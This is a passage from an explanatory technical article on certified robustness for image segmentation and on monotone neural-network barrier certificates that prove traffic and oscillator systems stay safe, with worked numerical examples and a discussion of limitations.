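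Suppose an image has 100 correctly labelled pixels, each with a certified radius of 0.1, and ε is 0.5. Considered separately, every pixel's label could change. But changing one label uses at least 0.01 (0.1²) of a total budget of 0.25 (0.5²), so at most 25 can change together, and at least 75% of the image stays correct.

The shared budget suits an application that can tolerate a few wrong pixels, provided the designer chooses the right pixels to count. A distant pedestrian who covers 1,000 pixels makes up 0.1% of a Cityscapes image, so a network could miss the whole person and still meet a certificate of 99.9% pixel accuracy. Massena and colleagues can also certify a chosen group of pixels or the share of a class that the network misses, which is closer to what a driver needs. The bounds are pessimistic because they account for every output change that the Lipschitz constant permits, including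 some that no input can produce. Like other ℓ2 certificates, they don't cover ordinary fog or rain.

### Safety proofs for large monotone systems

Some systems are themselves monotone. In a simple traffic model, for example, more cars now never means fewer cars later. Alavi and colleagues use this property to prove that such a system never reaches an unsafe state. They train a monotone network as a barrier certificate, a function whose value is below a chosen limit at every starting state and above it at every unsafe state. If the value can never rise from below the limit to above it as the system runs, the system stays safe.

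Suppose a road holds x thousand cars, and each minute x changes to 0.5x + u, where u is the number of arriving cars in thousands and is at most 1. The road starts with x at most 1 and becomes unsafe at x = 3. The barrier can be x itself, with a limit of 2. Among states within the limit, the worst case is x = 2 and u = 1, which gives 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. Lowering x or u can't raise the result, so this one calculation proves safety for all of the infinitely many states within the limit.

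The same reasoning works in many dimensions. If the system and the barrier are both monotone, checking the largest corner of a box covers every state in the box. Under mild conditions on how the method divides the states into boxes, the number of simulator runs grows linearly with the number of state variables. By contrast, a grid with two values for each of 1,000 variables would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ points. Alavi and colleagues certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659, while competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory.

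Alavi and colleagues proved that every safe monotone system has a monotone barrier certificate, provided that raising a state variable never makes an unsafe state safe. Under this condition, the monotonicity constraint on the network rules out no valid conclusion, unlike in malware detection. Traffic jams meet the condition, but a power grid that must avoid both high and low voltages does not meet it directly.

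The method assumes a monotone system and an accurate simulator, and it provides a proof only if training succeeds. Any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the proof may then fail even if the original system is safe. Before applying the method to a real road network, an engineer would have to check that extra cars never reduce later traffic, for example by causing drivers to turn back.
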